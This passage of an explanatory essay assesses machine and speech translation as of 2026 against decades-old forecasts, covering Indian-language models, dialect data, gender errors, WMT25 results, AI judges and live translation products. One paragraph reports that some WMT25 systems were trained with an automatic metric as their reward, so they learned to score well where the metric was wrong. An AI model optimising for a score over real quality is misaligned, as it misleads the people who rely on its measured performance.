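Other groups have extended the coverage to more languages. Reddy was chief guest when IIIT Hyderabad's language centre celebrated its 25th anniversary on 6 and 7 December 2024. IIIT Hyderabad's *LTRC turns 25* does not report what he said, but it describes the text translation models the centre released for the occasion. They translate between any two of 36 languages (1,260 directions), including Tulu, Bhojpuri and Magahi, none of which is an official language. The institute also helped build Adi Vaani, a translator for the tribal languages Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *IIITH Plays Key Role In Adi Vaani*, a test version of the app is available, and the developers plan to add Kui and Garo.

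Khapra's laboratory had a speech recognizer for all 22 official languages by 2024. In September 2026, AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, an education centre at IIT Madras, released four models, one each for speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and reading printed text from images. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reports that the recognizer covers 27 Indian languages and the text reader covers 23. Developers can download and adapt the models. The text reader may matter as much as the recognizer for Reddy's purpose, because an app could combine it with translation and synthesis to read an English electricity bill aloud in Telugu.

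Bhashini gives away its data and models, so multinational companies can take them as freely as any Indian student can. Sangal had reservations about this but concluded that restrictions would only keep the data from Indian researchers and start-ups. Reddy's Bengaluru lecture raises a different difficulty, because he called for laws under which all data belongs to the individual, however it was created. A villager's recorded voice is surely her data, and Reddy's 100,000 hours of recordings per language would have to come from a great many villagers.

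### Dialects, mixed speech and gender

A count of languages does not show the differences within each one. RESPIN, a project at the Indian Institute of Science, collects speech by dialect. According to Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data*, the project aims to collect about 1,000 hours from 2,000 speakers in each language, divided equally among three to five dialects. That is about 200 to 333 hours per dialect and half an hour per speaker.

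The speakers read aloud sentences about agriculture and finance, so the researchers know in advance what each recording should contain. But requiring speakers to read excludes many of the people Reddy wants to reach. In Kishanganj district, near the border between Bihar and West Bengal, older people speak an endangered local language best, but many of them cannot read the sentences. If younger, literate people make the recordings instead, the recognizer will learn from people who know the language less well. Recording spontaneous speech avoids this problem, but someone must then transcribe it, which is slow.

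Many Indians also mix languages within a sentence. A Telugu speaker who wants to know how much money is in her account may ask "Naa account lo balance entha?", using two English words in a Telugu sentence. A recognizer that expects only Telugu may replace "account" with a similar-sounding Telugu word, and a bank's voice assistant would then miss a key word in the question. Mixing also makes error counts less reliable, because writing "balance" in Latin letters counts as an error if the human transcript has the same word in Telugu script. IIIT Hyderabad's *LTRC* mentions research from 2019 on tweets that mix Hindi and English, which are easier to work with than speech because they need no transcription.

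Translation systems also make errors with gender. In Hindi, a man says "main jaaunga" for "I will go", and a woman says "main jaaungi". The English is the same for both, so the text alone doesn't show which form is correct, and existing systems often choose the masculine. The speaker's voice might indicate the right form, but in a cascade the recognizer discards it when it produces the transcript. Bhashini's courses are translated from English into Indian languages, the direction in which this error arises, so a woman's lecture could be translated with masculine verbs.

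Researchers at IIT Indore have built a tool called HGAST that corrects gendered verb forms in an existing translator's output, which saves the expense of retraining the translator. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. The tool also handles Gujarati. These are best-case figures and cover only gender, so a translation the tool has corrected can still contain other errors, such as the wrong medicine.

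## How the translation systems of 2025 and 2026 compare with the forecasts

The transfer systems of 1991 needed a new set of rules for every language pair. A modern translator is a neural network that learns from sentences people have already translated.

### How a network learns to translate

The reply in Kurematsu's phone call, that Mr. Satoh is not at his desk, would be "Satoh-san wa seki ni imasen" in Japanese. During training, the network receives this sentence and the start of the English one, "Mr. Satoh is", and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it gives "at" 60% and "not" 10%. The human translation continues with "not", so the training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make "not" more likely. The usual measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, which is 2.3 at 10% and 0.2 at 80%. After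 many millions of these corrections, the network can translate negative sentences that were not in its training data, without a hand-written rule for negation.

The Japanese word for "is not", *imasen*, comes last in its sentence, while English needs it near the start. Attention is the mechanism that links the two. Before choosing each English word, the network gives every Japanese word a relevance score $s$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

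$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If *imasen* scores 4, *Satoh-san* and *seki* ("desk") score 1 each and the two particles score 0, *imasen* gets 88% of the weight. The network then combines what it has stored about the five words in those proportions to predict "not". The word "his", two words later, has no obvious match in the Japanese, so the network has to infer it from the whole sentence.

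One network can learn many languages if each training example carries a label for the output language. What it learns from Hindi then helps it translate Bhojpuri, which has similar grammar and far less translated text. This helps even when a language has no translated text. In 2022 Google added 24 languages, with more than 300 million speakers, to Google Translate. According to Google's *Understanding the world through language*, the model learned them from text in each language alone, without translated examples.

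A direct model applies the same method to sound. It divides a recording into short slices, attends to those rather than written words, and produces speech in the other language. Because it doesn't transcribe the speech, it can carry over tone and rhythm, and it could in principle work for a language that nobody writes. But it needs recordings paired with their translations, which are much scarcer than paired text. A cascade can learn recognition from transcribed recordings and translation from documents, and the two collections can be unrelated.

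### A million times more computing power

Reddy told Markoff in 2018 that progress in recognizing spontaneous speech rested on "the same algorithms we did 30-40 years ago". He said researchers could now train them on huge amounts of data because they had a million times more computing power.

Reddy had good grounds for saying that the basic idea was about thirty years old. Waibel (2025), in *From Speech Science to Language Transparence*, a conference talk, recalled starting with small neural networks for single speech sounds and eventually scaling them up to whole interpreting systems. He had proposed the first of these networks in 1987, about thirty years before Reddy spoke. Written translation followed a similar path. The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI*, an article from March 2025, describes a component that Google Translate acquired in 2007. It estimated which words were likely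 to follow one another by counting them, a technique that researchers had popularised in the 1970s and 1980s. The scale was new, with trillions of words and more than a thousand computers.

Some of the methods were new, however. The transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current translators, dates from 2017, and its inventors first built it for translation. Another, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, came two years after Reddy's interview. It first trained on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech by predicting hidden stretches of the recordings, and then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate under 5% on clearly read English. An older recognizer could not have learned from untranscribed recordings just by using more computing power.

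These methods also depend on computing power, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Part of the transformer's advantage is that it makes better use of modern chips, because it can process all the words of a training sentence at once.

Recent results are mixed on whether better translation requires more computing. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, compares existing models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Thinking uses more computing per answer but leaves the network unchanged. It raises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 84.3 to 94.1 out of 100 when DeepSeek's own model is the judge, and from 79.0 to 82.7 when the judge is a model from OpenAI. However, *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) reports that Meta's specialised translation models, with 1 to 8 billion adjustable numbers,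 match or beat a general model with 70 billion.

Reddy was roughly half right about the importance of computing power. It was necessary, and it may explain most of the progress in the speech recognizers he knew best. It explains less of the progress in translation since 2017, and least of all the progress in languages with little data, where the gains came from methods that learn without transcripts or translated sentences. Reddy's own Harpy system had shown in the 1970s how much computation a better method can save.

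### The translating telephone

In 2021 Mani rated the telephone "mostly done", citing people's daily use of translation apps. Google's interpreter mode covered 44 languages. He gave no accuracy figures, and he said the systems could still fail on metaphors, slang, a physician's spoken treatment notes and languages with little data. In his 2019 Heidelberg list, Reddy had classed speech translation as unfinished. The two verdicts are compatible because Reddy had by then raised the target, while Mani was judging by the original one.

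In 2021, people using phones to translate a conversation mostly had to take turns speaking. Google's older cascade method often took 10 to 20 seconds and produced a generic voice, according to Google's *How AI made Meet’s language translation possible*. The team replacing it for video meetings expected the work to take five years, but finished in two.

In June 2026 the company released a successor that starts translating aloud before the speaker has finished. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* says the model handles more than 70 languages, stays a few seconds behind the speaker, and preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. In Google Meet, speech translation had covered only five languages, always to or from English. The new model allows more than 2,000 language combinations, although at first only selected business customers could try them.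 Android users can hold the phone to one ear and hear the translation as they would on an ordinary call. Grab, a ride-hailing company whose users make over 10 million voice calls a month, has been testing the model for conversations between drivers and passengers.

Those claims come from a vendor and include no error rate. Reviewers who tried rival products were less impressed. In *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*, written for the British consumer group Which?, Habib had four bilingual speakers chat about subjects such as their holidays while a listener wore Apple's earphones, half the time with background noise. The feature supported nine languages. The translations were generally accurate, but British Airways came out as "Briti shareway", and some of the Spanish was translated word for word. Noise slowed the system down and left long pauses. Even in a quiet room, the listener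 heard the speaker and Apple's assistant, Siri, at the same time, which made it hard to concentrate.

Timekettle's LiveTalk earphones work with 54 languages, according to Cervantes (2026), in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn*. Jennings (2026), in *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, called the translation excellent and found that the written translation appeared almost immediately, but the spoken translation took about seven seconds. That delay adds more than two minutes to a conversation of twenty turns. The earphones also need a good signal. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, judged the whole technology "far from mature" in real-world use.

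Today's systems are still a great advance by the three requirements of 1988. The recognizers accept unrehearsed speech on any subject, the best synthesizers preserve some of the speaker's voice, and the translators handle incomplete sentences well enough for people to follow. Mani's "mostly done" was too optimistic in 2021 but is about right now for a few dozen languages on a reasonably quiet line. Proper names remain a weakness, so callers who ask for someone by name still need to check that they have the right person.

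### Written translation between 100 languages

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the largest regular test of machine translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on 30 language pairs. They used recent texts to reduce the chance that the systems had already seen them. For news, social media and speech, they picked the passages that a program predicted would be hardest. For half the pairs, bilingual annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

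The best system's average was 90.1 from English to Czech, 91.4 to Japanese and 82.1 to Italian. Different people judged each language, so these scores don't show which language is easier. The best system scored 94.5 for Bhojpuri, for example, but machines are unlikely to write better Bhojpuri than Italian.

The error counts come closer to Reddy's 5%. Across all the systems that people judged, translations from English to Japanese averaged 1.0 minor and 0.2 major errors per passage, and translations from English to Icelandic averaged 3.2 minor and 1.7 major. The English passages averaged about 111 words in seven sentences, so the counts can be roughly converted to error rates.

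| | English to Japanese | English to Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per 100 words | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Sentences with any error, at most | 17% | 67% |
| Sentences with a major error, at most | 3% | 23% |

The sentence figures are upper limits because several errors may fall in one sentence. The best systems would do better than these averages, and scores would also be better on easier texts. Still, as the ambiguity in Reddy's challenge would suggest, the result depends on what the 5% refers to. Both pairs pass if it refers to wrong words (counting each marked error as one word), but only Japanese passes if it refers to sentences with serious errors. Icelandic has about 400,000 speakers and would not make most lists of the top 100 languages.

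The best models now translate between languages other than English nearly as well as they translate to or from English, though the gap remains wide in some products. Only three of the WMT25 pairs left out English. The best system scored 92.3 from Czech to Ukrainian and 91.6 from Czech to German, but these are European languages with plenty of text, and Czech and Ukrainian are related. *Hy-MT3* reports a wider test, in which Tencent ran its largest model, which covers 102 languages, on 33 of them in all 1,056 directions. The model averaged 94.8 on pairs of English with a language other than Chinese, and 92.1 on pairs with neither English nor Chinese. The same averages for iFlytek's commercial translator were 87.1 and 77.6.

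Tencent tested another 64 languages only to and from Chinese and English. The full set of 102 languages has 10,302 translation directions, and the two tests covered about an eighth of them. They did not measure how well the model translates Telugu into Finnish or Swahili into Khmer, for example.

Those comparisons used tidy test sentences. Tencent also tested the model on 5,000 samples of real-world material, from sports reports to legal texts. At least one mistranslation appeared in 31.8% of the translations, down from 56% for the previous version but still far above 5%. Many of the errors must be small, since only 2.2% of the translations scored below 60.

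### Why scores and people disagree

Two AI judges found those mistranslations. Translations are now normally scored this way because human scoring is slow and expensive. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that older automatic measures no longer match human judgement well, and that strong language models do better. However, language models are far from neutral judges.

At the 2025 WMT contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the same Hunyuan family as Tencent's later models, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one of the language pairs. When people judged the translations, it fell well below the leaders, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues noted that some competitors had used one of the automatic scoring methods as a reward during training. This trains a system to produce translations that score well by that method, even where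 the method is wrong. For the 2026 contest, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

AI judges may also be biased towards certain kinds of translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have penalised human translators for departing from the structure of the original, which good translators do on purpose.

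Human ratings aren't a reliable standard either. Tencent had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the scores for the same translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Repeated runs of the AI judge differed by about 3 points. When asked which of two translations was better, the AI judge agreed with a panel of experts 59.9% of the time, and the average annotator agreed with the panel 54.7% of the time, both only slightly better than chance. The AI judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy, because it could make the same mistake on every run.

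In WMT25, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. This suggests that machines now match or beat an ordinary professional on many texts, at least when annotators are counting errors. It is weaker evidence that readers would enjoy a machine-translated novel.

### From clean text to a consulting room

Speech was the hardest material in WMT25. The organisers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from online videos and supplied automatic transcripts, which the systems could use or ignore. From English to Estonian, the best system scored 83.0 on news and 71.0 on speech, and for Italian, 86.1 and 71.9. Speech scored only about one point lower than news for Icelandic, and higher than news for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues thought the lower scores were likely caused by recognition errors, a long-standing weakness of the cascade.

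Even this test covered only the first two stages. The systems produced written translations, so nobody measured whether a synthesizer would have pronounced them clearly or how long a listener would have waited. The clips were also mostly of people addressing an audience, in lectures, interviews and lifestyle videos.

A medical consultation presents difficulties that a benchmark of clean sentences does not include. The patient may be in pain, speak a dialect, interrupt, point at something or use a word for a symptom that only their family uses. The doctor may be wearing a mask beside a noisy machine. In Tencent's real-world test, the model scored 92.3 on medical texts, above its overall average of 91.3, so written medicine was not especially difficult for it. That result does not show how well a translator would handle a doctor's spoken explanation of how to take tablets.

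The consequences of an error also depend on the setting. A tourist who hears "Briti shareway" can work out what it means. The University of Edinburgh article cites studies in which translation errors in healthcare could have caused serious harm, and notes that people tend to trust a translation that reads easily even when it is misleading. Most users seem to know the risk. In a 2022 survey of 1,200 people, only about 2% of their uses of machine translation were in high-stakes situations, such as dealing with healthcare workers or the police.

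### All languages

The number of languages a universal translator could cover today depends heavily on the task. Google Translate handled text in 249 languages in early 2025, under 4% of the world's 7,000. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* raised that to more than 1,600, or about 23%. Meta's speech recognizer, Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, also covers more than 1,600 languages, but it only transcribes speech and does not translate it. Live speech-to-speech translation is available in about 70 languages.

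Coverage also differs by direction. Costa-jussà found that existing models could often interpret a language with little data but frequently failed to write it faithfully. Meta's models write many more languages coherently, and Costa-jussà considers understanding close to solved for the 1,600. With a telephone built on the older models, an English-speaking doctor might well understand a Maasai speaker describing her illness, but she could not rely on the translation of the doctor's answer. In WMT25, the best system translating from English into Maasai scored 11.5 out of 100. The annotators agreed poorly with one another about Maasai, but no plausible correction would raise that score to the level of a usable translation.

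Meta tested writing in the 1,600 languages by translating into them from English. Supporting conversation between every pair of these languages would require translation in more than 2.5 million directions, nearly all of which are untested.

Waibel's assessment in 2025 carries some weight because he is not a pessimist. Despite his doubts in 1997, he had built a simultaneous translator by 2005. He later put a speech translator on a phone and sold the company that made it to Facebook, and he is a research fellow at Zoom. He said that systems had reached human parity on popular benchmarks, and that his generation is the one making global communication a common reality. But he also said that a world free of language barriers "has not yet been reached", and asked what science was still missing. If he is right that new science is needed, more computing power alone will not fulfil Reddy's forecast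 for 2031.

| Forecast | Nearest measurement | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating telephone (1988; thirty years according to Mani, though Reddy's address set no deadline) | More than 70 languages, a few seconds behind (Google); generally accurate but slower in noise in a test of Apple's nine-language system (Habib) | Mostly achieved for widely spoken languages |
| Any of the top 100 languages to any other, in writing, under 5% error (2019, no date) | 102 languages, with all pairs tested for 33; mistranslations in 31.8% of real-world samples (*Hy-MT3*) | Number of languages achieved; accuracy achieved for some pairs if the 5% counts words, but not if it counts faulty samples |
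| The same from speech to speech (2019, no date) | About 70 languages, with no published error rate; speech was the hardest material in WMT25 (Kocmi and colleagues) | Not achieved |
| Universal translator for all languages (2021, due by June 2031) | Text in 1,600 of about 7,000 languages (Costa-jussà); live speech in about 70 | Not achieved; live speech would need a hundredfold increase in languages in under five years |
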